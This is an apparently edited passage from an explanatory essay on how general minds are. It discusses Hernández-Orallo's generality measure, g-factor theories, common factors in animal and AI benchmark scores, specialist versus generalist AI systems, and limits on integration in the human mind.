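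For agents in between, the formula also takes a square root. The published version puts a negative number under the root for anyone more general than Omar, so it works only if we take the root of the difference's absolute value and then restore the sign. The root makes weak generality look stronger than it is. For example, an agent whose success fell in a straight line from 57% on the easiest tasks to 43% on the hardest would score about 0.31.

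### General but not very able

*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) presents an earlier version of the measure and compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to difficulty 2. Both are as general as possible, although the first is more capable. That version looked only at how mixed an agent's results were at each difficulty, so Priya would apparently have scored as well as Nora, since neither has mixed results at any difficulty. The 2021 version corrects this by penalising agents that succeed on harder tasks but fail easier ones.

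If we count tasks instead, the agent that reaches 5 is more general, because it can do everything the other can and more. Under the 2021 measure, the extra tasks count as capability rather than generality. The measure therefore shows how few gaps a mind has below its limit, and only among the tasks in the test. A program that solved every chess problem up to some difficulty would get a perfect generality score on a test of only chess problems, even if it could do nothing else.

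A fully general agent has no gaps in its abilities, so we can predict which tasks it will solve if we know its capability. We can also rank such agents, because the more capable of any two can do everything the other can.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that limited resources favour minds like this. Suppose a brain has 10 units of resources, and a task of difficulty *n* uses *n* of them. The brain could handle four tasks, of difficulty 1, 2, 3 and 4, or a single task of difficulty 10. Handling four is better if all these tasks are equally common and rewarding, but real tasks are not equally rewarding. A bat that lives on moths may do better to spend most of its resources on the hard problem of catching them.

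### People, programs, monkeys and rats

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to results from many tests, including four with their own difficulty scales. The last column of the table gives the correlation between capability and normalised generality. A negative figure would mean that more capable participants tended to be less general.

| Test | Participants | What makes a task difficult | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
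|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as its size | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Length and running time of a program that produces the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | 1,472 people, 5 macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the picture | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |

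Each person attempted 23 mazes, trying in each to find a route that collected as many yellow dots as possible. About 13% scored below zero for generality, which means they did better on hard mazes than on easy ones. They may have been using strategies that suited only some mazes, but with so few mazes, a couple of careless mistakes could also have produced a negative score.

The mazes are the best evidence here on whether generality falls as ability rises. Among the 496 people who did them, the correlation between ability and generality was 0.03 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.06 to 0.12), which makes a strong trend in either direction unlikely. Among the 48 people who did the letter series, abler people tended to be more general (correlation 0.36).

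On the letter series, two specialist programs that searched for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series but failed simple ones with other kinds of pattern. For example, a program that looks only for constant steps can continue A, D, G, J with M, but might not be able to continue A, A, B, A, A, B.

In the object-recognition test, participants saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People were the most capable group and the most general. The correlation of 0.92 between ability and generality is based on only eight groups: people, macaques and each of the six networks. The pictures also covered a narrow range of difficulty, and an able group that gets nearly everything right in such a range will almost automatically look general. Hernández-Orallo and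 colleagues say the design itself may have caused the correlation.

The rats had to tell a new odour from one they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. If a rat's memory had a fixed capacity, its success should have dropped sharply at some number of odours. Instead, it declined slightly and gradually. Guessing may partly explain the lack of a sharp drop, because a rat that remembers nothing still has an even chance of choosing correctly. If Nora guessed on every task above 5 and got half of them right, her normalised generality would fall from 1 to about 0.82. The rats' correlation shows very little, because with ten animals the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

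Across all thirteen of their analyses, which include chess programs and video games, ten correlations are positive and three are negative, but most are close to zero. These results count against the idea that able individuals usually have more gaps. They don't test the claim by Kelly and others that a mind has to give up some abilities to gain others, because each test covers a narrow group of tasks. For example, a person could be equally good at every kind of maze and still have neglected music to practise them.

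We also can't use the scores to tell whether people are more general than rats, because the people's 0.31 is for mazes and the rats' 0.28 is for odours, and the two tasks have different scales of difficulty. Even when people and programs take the same test, which group is more general can depend on the test. On another benchmark, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues still think their results suggest that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of 2021.

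All of these scores measure what participants could already do. To measure what a mind can learn, a tester would need to rate how hard each skill is to acquire, which depends on the help available and the learner's existing skills. This has been described as a research programme for years to come.

### Are humans only more intelligent than chimpanzees?

A contributor to an online discussion of AI argues that humans are much more intelligent than chimpanzees but hardly more general, much as someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but not more general. Animals constantly predict what they will sense next, act on their predictions, and learn from their errors, a method that works in almost any physical situation. On this view, a mouse's brain is a small version of ours, in the way that a small language model can have the same design as a large one.

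Under this measure, the position is at least coherent. If chimpanzees could do every task up to difficulty 3 and humans every task up to difficulty 8, they would be equally general. The disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore partly about words. In his LessWrong article, he counts the domains that humans can learn, so building space probes adds to human generality. The contributor would call building them a difficult task that requires more intelligence.

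But the disagreement is also factual. If chimpanzees are as general as we are, they should manage the easy tasks in every domain where we manage hard ones. Language seems to be an exception. Many three-year-olds can say something about what they did yesterday, and no chimpanzee has been shown to do this. The contributor could reply that telling even a short story is very difficult, and feels easy only because humans are so well equipped for it.

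Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report a mean normalised generality of 0.91 for humans, chimpanzees and orangutans on a set of tests of physical and social thinking. This is high, but we can't tell from a single figure for all three species whether one is more general than another. The humans in the original study were also children of about two and a half, and the tests had to be ones apes could take, which ruled out most uses of language.

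The argument that all animals predict and act may be about self-sufficiency rather than breadth. *Horizontal vs vertical generality* distinguishes the ability to contribute to many different tasks, as calculators and search engines do, from the ability to complete tasks efficiently with little outside help, as animals and plants do. Unlike a calculator, a mouse can manage without help, but that doesn't mean it can do many kinds of task.

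The contributor also thinks evolution would have removed any blind spot that was easy to fix, but evolution removes blind spots that matter in an animal's usual surroundings, and an animal can have many others that cause no trouble until those surroundings change. Male jewel beetles, for example, try to mate with beer bottles, which they mistake for females. Their way of recognising a mate worked well until people started dropping bottles.

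The contributor's own doubts are about culture. Before brains evolved, species adapted mainly through natural selection. Brains let individual animals learn within a lifetime, and language later let humans build on what earlier generations had learned. The contributor concedes that if culture counts as a new level of generality, humans are more general than other animals after all. There might also be further levels that only a much more intelligent mind could reach.

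### Difficult for whom?

The measure's main weakness is that its results depend on the difficulty scale. If we reversed the scale, so that the hardest tasks counted as the easiest, Priya would count as fully general and Nora would score −1. Suppose Omar fails half the tasks at every level because he can't interpret pictures. If the scale rated every picture task as harder than every other task, he would count as fully general too, because he would solve everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it.

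Different minds find different things difficult, as Moravec's paradox shows for people and computers. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) argues that a valid measure of difficulty must be specific to an agent, because some agents specialise and some even do worse on problems that are supposed to be easier. But if we rated tasks separately for each agent, by how often it failed them, no agent would do better on harder tasks than on easier ones, so even a chess program would look general. To compare two minds we need a shared scale, though it may suit one of them better.

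*On the Measure of a Model* (2025), which recommends the measure for language models, assumes that difficulty increases with the resources a task requires. The problem remains, because the resources required depend on what is doing the task. The scale for the letter series comes from the theory of computing, so it is less tied to human abilities, but it still needs a choice of reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's formula does.

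Even two reasonable scales of difficulty can give different results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that identify species of iris from petal and sepal measurements. They first rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On this scale, the more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32. They then rated each flower by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify it, and the correlation became 0.11. Changing the scale also changed which program was the most capable and which was the most general.

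Later work by the same group replaces the single scale with several. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, introduces a method called ADeLe. According to *Scales++* (2025), in ADeLe a language model uses 18 sets of written criteria to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each task requires abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and verbal comprehension. Testers can then describe an AI system with a profile of abilities instead of one score for generality.

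These profiles can explain some apparent contradictions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* reports that researchers disagreed about whether AI can reason partly because their tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities. A model can pass an easy test of reasoning and fail a hard one without having a gap in its range of abilities.

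The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that humans, animals and machines may all share a moderate number of basic capabilities, to different degrees. If so, the same scales might eventually work for very different minds. For now, people choose which abilities to measure and write the criteria. The scales cover verbal expression and knowledge of social science but not echolocation, so they would miss much of what bats do best.

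## Whether abilities rise and fall together in people, animals and AI systems

If a wide range of tasks depends on a few basic capabilities, individuals who have more of those capabilities should do better across the whole range. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in people for over a century, and other researchers have looked in animals and AI systems. It appears in all three, weakly in animals and very strongly in AI systems. But the pattern can also appear among minds with no general capacity.

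### The g factor in people

Spearman based the idea of a g factor on children's school grades, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. Researchers have since found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests in many cultures, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

The g factor summarises how abilities rise and fall together. To estimate it, a researcher gives several tests to many people and finds the weighted total of the scores that accounts for the most variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, this total accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)/*k* of the variance. That is 20% for five unrelated tests and 60% for five tests with correlations of 0.5.

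Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says that the general factor, g, usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. Estimates of g from quite different sets of tests also correlate above 0.95, so g depends little on which tests the researcher chooses.

The cause of g is much less certain. Spearman suggested "mental energy", and later psychologists have proposed mental processing speed, working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) and brain size. All of these seem to matter, but none is generally accepted as the single cause.

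### Abilities that help one another

Abilities may rise and fall together without a single cause. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares the mind with a lake. Suppose ecologists measure water quality, plants and fish in many lakes and find that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. Clean water helps plants grow and plants shelter fish, so an advantage in one respect spreads to others. Ecologists can explain the pattern this way without positing a "lake energy".

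Abilities could help one another in the same way as a child develops. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. This theory is known as mutualism. In its mathematical model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off at

x*ᵢ* = K*ᵢ* + Σ M*ᵢⱼ* × x*ⱼ*, added up over all the other abilities *j*

- x*ᵢ* is the final level of ability *i*.
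- K*ᵢ* is the level it would reach without help, which depends on things like the size of the relevant brain areas.
- M*ᵢⱼ* is how much each point of ability *j* adds to ability *i*.

Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each point of one adds half a point to the other. Suppose also that four people's limits for vocabulary are unrelated to their limits for reasoning.

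| | Vocabulary without help | Reasoning without help | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Bill | 10 | 20 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Cleo | 20 | 10 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Dan | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The correlation between the two abilities is zero without help and 0.8 at the end. A psychologist who tested only the adults would find a strong common factor, although nothing in the model corresponds to it.

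*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Rogier Kievit and colleagues, 2017) looked for this kind of help in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single g factor. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

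These studies followed people as they developed, which makes them more informative than correlations measured at a single age. But they didn't change anyone's vocabulary to see whether reasoning changed too. A child whose parents read to her every evening might start with a larger vocabulary but improve faster at puzzles because of something else her parents do.

### Tests that share some of their processes

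Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, offer another explanation that doesn't assume a general ability. They propose that answering a test question usually takes several mental processes. Some, such as controlling attention, are useful in many domains, and others in only one, such as reading. Any two tests are likely to share some processes, so their scores correlate, but no process is needed for every question on every test.

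*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, under the theory, strength in one process can make up for weakness in another if both belong to the same domain, but processes used across many domains can't make up for one another. Someone who is easily distracted may therefore do badly on many different tests, even if her other mental processes work very well.

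If this is right, an IQ score is more like a price index than a temperature. Unlike a thermometer, which responds to the heat in a room, a price index combines the prices of goods such as bread and petrol without measuring any hidden quantity that makes them dearer. Kovacs and Conway (2019) similarly describe IQ as an index of specific abilities.

The idea that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping processes is much older than Kovacs and Conway's work, and Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised several objections to it. One is that some very narrow tests are strongly related to g, although a narrow test should use few processes. Another is that repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem very similar, yet scores on the two tasks correlate only modestly. Kovacs and Conway can partly answer these objections by saying that a narrow test may depend heavily on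 one widely used process, and that reversing a list takes more control of attention than repeating it in order.

### Three explanations for the same correlations

Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.5. Each of the following would produce exactly these correlations.

| Explanation | What would produce correlations of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| One general capacity | Half the variance in each test comes from the capacity, and the other half is particular to that test |
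| Mutualism | Three abilities have unrelated limits, and each point of one adds a fifth of a point to each of the others |
| Process overlap | There are three unrelated processes, A, B and C, and the tests use A and B, B and C, and A and C |

In the last row, a score is assumed to be the sum of two processes, which leaves out Kovacs and Conway's claim about weak processes. In all three cases, a single factor accounts for two-thirds of the variance, and no analysis of these correlations could tell the cases apart.

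Evidence from brain injuries could help distinguish the two explanations. If an injury destroyed process A, someone would do worse on two of the tests and as well as before on the third, whereas losing a general capacity would affect all three. Injuries often affect some abilities and spare others. This counts against the simplest version of a general capacity, though its defenders can reply that an injury may damage something that only one test requires.

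None of these explanations makes humans more or less general, because g describes only how people differ from one another.

### General intelligence in animals

In a 2003 study, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, such as finding their way through a maze and telling odours apart. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variance in the mice's performance. This is close to the human range, but with five tasks, an average correlation of only about 0.23 between them is enough to produce it.

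Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed studies of this kind in 2017. They concluded that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still have to show that the common factor reflects intelligence, especially in primates. They also proposed that animals have two kinds of module. Some develop automatically, while others form through learning and practice, as when a child who used to spell out each letter learns to recognise whole words at a glance. If many animals can build modules of the second kind, humans may differ from them mainly in the number and variety they build.

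The main objections concern what the common factor means. A mouse that is hungry and calm may do well on every task with a food reward, while a frightened mouse does badly on all of them, so temperament could produce the correlations. Buskell also found several meanings of "general intelligence" in Burkart and colleagues' proposal, and we can't assess their explanation of how it evolved until we know which meaning they intend.

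The correlations may also be weaker than single studies suggest. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). At that level, scores on one task account for about 3% of the variance in scores on another. Five tasks that all correlated at 0.185 would still give a leading factor with 35% of the variance, so a factor of that size can come from weak correlations.

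But animal tests are often unreliable, which weakens the correlations between them. A distracted animal will score poorly whatever its ability. If half the variance in each test were noise, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.37. Poirier and colleagues' result shows that the evidence for a common factor in animals is weak, but it doesn't rule one out.

Researchers also compare species, and some use a capital G for a factor on which species differ. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues analysed reports of behaviour in 62 primate species. Species with more reports of tool use also tended to have more reports of social learning, innovation and deception, and one factor accounted for over 65% of the variance. This pattern bears more directly on generality than differences between individual mice do, because it suggests that a primate species good at one kind of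 flexible behaviour is usually good at others.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes. In one, participants had to keep track of a reward after it moved. The social tests covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what others see or intend.

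On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape got 33% to 36%. If humans simply had more of a general capacity, the children should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills give children access to all the knowledge in their culture.

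The social tests may have favoured the children. In a 2008 letter to *Science*, Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that humans tested all the participants, so only the children dealt with their own species. An ape that fails to follow a human's gaze might follow another ape's. The children also had a parent nearby, while a barrier usually separated the apes from the experimenter.

Equal scores on the physical tasks also don't prove that the species have equal capacity. A child's brain is still developing at two and a half, while many of the apes were adolescents or adults. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who think humans have a larger general capacity for information, could say that the children hadn't yet reached it. But testing human adults instead would make it harder to rule out the effects of culture, because they have had decades of schooling and conversation.

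### How much of human breadth comes from culture

Henrich often supports his case for culture with stories of explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. The Yandruwandha people gave them cakes of nardoo, a fern whose spore cases are safe to eat only after careful preparation. The explorers learned to gather nardoo but probably left out some of the preparation. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

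The explorers had ordinary human brains, so a human brain alone isn't enough to learn how to live in an unfamiliar place in the time available. The Yandruwandha had inherited a method from many generations, so they didn't need to be better than the explorers at working things out. Someone can follow a method without knowing why each step matters.

A 2014 experiment by Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues shows how knowledge can build up over generations. People tried to copy a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, then passed on what they had learned to the next generation. Each learner had access to either one person from the previous generation or five. After ten generations, those with five teachers were much better at the task than those with one. The later learners had better material to learn from but weren't more intelligent than the earlier ones.

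Henrich also argued in 2004 that a group can lose skills if it has too few people to learn from. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and he suggested that the island's small population gradually lost complex tools. Other researchers dispute both the history and the explanation, so the experiment is better evidence than the Tasmanian case.

Culture can change what a single person can do without help. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported on the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Pirahã adults could set out as many balloons as there were spools of thread when they could see the spools, but they made more mistakes when they had to remember the number. Someone who has learned to count can use that skill in trade, cooking and music, so a cultural invention can give a person something like a new general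 ability.

But a chimpanzee can't acquire the breadth of human abilities just by joining a human culture. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months and treated the two alike. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never said a word.

We therefore can't say that some percentage of human breadth comes from brains and the rest from culture, any more than we can say what percentage of a field's area comes from its length. How much each matters depends on whether "general" refers to what people can already do or what they can learn. People 30,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours, but none of them could do algebra, so culture accounts for most of the difference between what they did and what we do. Their babies could presumably have learned algebra in a modern school, but the chimpanzee Gua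 could not have, so the ability to learn such things must also depend on the individual brain.

### Common factors in AI systems

Language models also draw on human culture, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, standard sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The common factor in these scores is usually stronger than the one in human scores.

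In an early large analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac concluded that their general factor reflected achievement more than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little sign of an ability to solve new kinds of problem. Two analyses from 2026, Krakauer's and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, also checked how much of the pattern comes from newer models being better at nearly everything. The table shows how much of the variance the leading factor captured.

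| | Models | Benchmarks | Leading factor | After adjusting for release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | About 66% | Not reported |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Zhu's, for instance, are shares of the variance the benchmarks have in common, and some of the 96 "models" are the same model under different settings. Zhu's sample is also too small to measure the effect of release date well. The drop was 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. Adjusting for date also removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing.

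Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024. Four models are too few to establish a decline. In Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026, a single component still accounted for 79% of the total variance.

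When Krakauer removed the common factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. Removing a factor that weights five benchmarks equally forces what is left of each model's scores to add up to zero, so the remaining correlations would average about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs. More interestingly, advanced mathematics stayed positively correlated with advanced science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming.

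*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six descriptions of how the answers of more than 4,000 openly available models might be related. One of the best combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. A description with separate factors and no general one was almost as good at predicting answers not used to fit it, but worse at explaining why the benchmarks correlate. Many of these models are modified versions of a few originals, so they aren't thousands of independent cases.

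Researchers don't agree on the number of factors either. Zhu cites one study that found three factors across 29 models and another that found eight across 60. The number depends partly on how large a factor must be to count, and partly on which benchmarks the researchers include, since tests without music can't reveal a factor for musical ability.

### "Claudiness" and what one factor leaves out

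The research organisation Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single score for general capability. The index works because models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others. When Epoch AI compared rankings, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between those in different categories.

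In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the leading component captures about half the variance in the scores behind the index. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, but it has a recognisable pattern. Models that score high on it are relatively good at long tasks that involve using a computer and relatively bad at vision and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the article calls the component "Claudiness".

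A single index can therefore predict most scores and still leave out real information. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of twelve benchmarks from their scores on the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors had this advantage only with simpler, linear methods, and the average did better with another family of methods that fitted the data less well.

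AI models may also show a general factor and still differ from people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, then gave ten models and small groups of people tests that psychologists use on patients. In one test, participants open boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The eleven people who took it did well but made some mistakes, and were almost perfect when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score on that version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also got a description in words.

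People had trouble remembering where they had looked, while the models had trouble using a picture of the same information. A common factor among models can't reveal a weakness that all of them share, and the g factor has the same limit in people.

### What training data and companies' choices do to the evidence

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because companies work on all of them.

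Suppose three companies have budgets of 20, 40 and 60, and each spends half on legal training data and half on chemistry data. If each unit of spending adds a point and training in one subject doesn't help with the other, their models score 10, 20 and 30 in both. The scores in the two subjects correlate perfectly, although there is no common ability. Now suppose each company has a budget of 40, but they spend 10, 20 and 30 on law and the rest on chemistry. The correlation is now −1, although the skills and the training method haven't changed.

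The general factor in AI scores therefore partly reflects how much companies differ in resources compared with how much they differ in priorities. Most companies want models that can do nearly everything and test them on the same well-known benchmarks, which strengthens the factor. Claudiness seems to reflect a small difference in priorities, since Anthropic has concentrated on programming. Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world.

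Shared training data causes a similar problem. Larger models usually learn more from the same text than smaller ones, so they do better in law, chemistry and history together. Abilities can therefore correlate across models even if learning chemistry doesn't help a model with law, just as a large library is better than a small one on most subjects without its chemistry books improving its law books.

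AI systems may still have some common ability. A model that learns to follow a long argument might use that skill in both law and chemistry. The correlations don't show how much this happens. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no company has prepared for, but acknowledges that outsiders rarely know what a model's training included. A more direct test would be to train a model on one skill alone and see which others improve.

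### Specialist and generalist AI systems

Comparing specialist systems with generalist ones is another test of the specialisation view. If a mind has to give up breadth to be very good at something, specialists should win in their own domains. For decades they did. AlphaGo was a typical specialist, superhuman at Go and unable to do anything else. Then language models trained only to predict the next word in ordinary text began to beat specialist programs at many language tasks.

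In February 2025, OpenAI published a direct comparison between a specialized model and a general one. It had adapted the specialized model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and engineers had written strategies for choosing which of the model's many attempts to submit. That model finished around the middle of the field. A later general model, o3, scored high enough for a gold medal without such strategies, on the same problems and under the same limit on submissions.

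In mathematics, too, general models have outscored specialist systems. In 2024 two specialist Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. Some problems took the systems up to three days. In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 on the new problems, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Google's model was still partly specialised, since it had received extra training on solutions and some advice about Olympiad problems.

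In chess, by contrast, general models did poorly. o3 won a tournament between several of them in August 2025, but Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. His own rating was over 2,800, and the best chess programs are stronger still.

The difference may lie in how much each domain shares with others. Contest mathematics and programming both require a system to understand a written problem, break it into steps and check them, and a general model learns these skills from many kinds of text. Searching millions of chess positions is of little use for anything else, so general training is less likely to make a model good at it.

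Concentrating on one domain may also weaken other abilities less than it first appears. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. But two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, scored within one point of their general scores in mathematics and kept their relative strength in software engineering. These scores compare models with one another, so they don't show whether mathematics and software engineering are equally easy for Claude.

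A fair test of the specialisation view would hold resources constant, and none of these contests did. OpenAI's o3 was newer than the specialist model it beat and was trained with more computing power. On the specialisation view, a mind with fixed resources must choose what to be good at, so a generalist with far more resources can win without contradicting it. In chess, the specialist wins easily even with fewer resources. A program running on a phone can beat Carlsen, while o3 needed a data centre to play like a club player.

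## How well the parts of the human mind work together

A person could have many strong abilities that never shared information, and the g factor wouldn't show this. To judge how integrated the human mind is, we need to know whether knowledge in one part can reach another, how much the mind can bring together at once, whether practice at one task helps with others, and whether all of a person's beliefs guide them at the same time.

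### Illusions that survive correction

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor argued that only some of the mind consists of encapsulated modules. Perception and the early stages of understanding speech, he argued, work quickly and automatically, without using what the person knows. But when a person forms a belief, anything she knows might turn out to matter. A detective trying to work out who stole a painting, for example, may need to combine a train timetable, the price of insurance and the way a dog behaves around strangers.

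In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The line with arrowheads that fold back over it looks shorter than the line with fins that spread outwards.

In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits measured how much longer the arrowhead line had to be before people judged the two lines equal. American students needed it to be about 20% longer, but San foragers in the Kalahari barely experienced the illusion. Some researchers infer that years spent among square-cornered buildings tune the visual system. If so, long experience can change a module even though learning a new fact can't. In 2025 Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this inference, partly because the illusion also affects some animals, including fish.

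Other experiments seem to show beliefs changing what people see, though in one of them the participants had probably guessed what the experimenters expected. People wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper, but the effect disappeared when later experimenters told people that the backpack held equipment for the study.

Encapsulation does us little harm in cases like these. A carpenter who sees the Müller-Lyer illusion can still trust her tape measure, so she acts on the correct belief that the lines are equal even though they look unequal.

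### Four items and one decision at a time

Knowledge that can move freely between parts of the mind still has to fit into working memory. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that young adults can hold about four chunks at once if they can't rehearse or regroup them. A chunk is anything a person remembers as a single item, so the letters FBI are one chunk for most Americans but may be three for someone who has never heard of the agency.

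In a typical experiment, several coloured squares appear briefly and vanish. About a second later one square returns, and the person says whether its colour has changed. Cowan estimates the number of squares in memory as

K = N × (H − F)

- N is the number of squares.
- H is how often the person correctly reports a change.
- F is how often the person reports a change when there was none.

Subtracting F, the false alarm rate, corrects for lucky guesses. Someone who sees eight squares, notices 70% of the changes and raises false alarms 20% of the time has a K of 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4.

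The limit seems to affect reasoning too. In 2005 Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others, so the graphs were hard to work through in parts. People did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. A theory that nobody can understand one part at a time, which is the difficult case for Deutsch, would reach this limit long before it had a million conditions.

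People can get round the limit by making each chunk larger. A student known as S.F. could at first repeat about seven random digits, but after more than 200 hours of practice he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner, so he remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a fast time for the mile. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat only about six.

Choosing what to do causes a separate delay. Harold Pashler studied it by giving people two easy tasks almost at once. In a typical version, a person hears a tone and then sees a letter, and has to say whether the tone was high or low and press the key that matches the letter. The tasks use different senses and different muscles, but the sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer the person takes to respond to the letter.

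Pashler's explanation is that we can perceive one thing while choosing a response to another, but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that in each task, perceiving the stimulus takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and carrying it out takes 100, and that a dim letter takes an extra 50 to perceive.

| Gap between tone and letter | Response time, clear letter | Response time, dim letter |
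|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 550 | 550 |
| 100 milliseconds | 500 | 500 |
| 500 milliseconds | 400 | 450 |

When the gap between the tone and the letter is short, dimming the letter should make no difference, because the person can finish perceiving it while still choosing a response to the tone. Pashler and James Johnston reported in 1989 that dimming did matter less at short gaps, as this explanation predicts.

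With enough practice, some people lose almost all of the delay. Their two choices may no longer compete, or each may have become so quick that they rarely coincide. But practice doesn't always remove it. In a driving simulator, people braked later when they had just responded to something else, although braking is a very familiar task.

### Skills that don't spread

S.F.'s trouble with letters fits a general pattern. Practice at one task often helps with similar tasks, but far transfer, to tasks that have little in common with the practised one, is rare. If the parts of the mind shared their machinery freely, practising one task might instead be expected to improve many others.

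*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many experiments. Together they covered 332 samples and 21,968 people, who had trained their working memory, played video games, or learned music or chess, among other activities. The table shows how much more the trained groups improved than the comparison groups, in standard deviations.

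| | Near transfer, from memory training to other memory tests | Far transfer, from all kinds of training |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Corrected for unpublished results | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Only studies with active comparison groups | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.00 |

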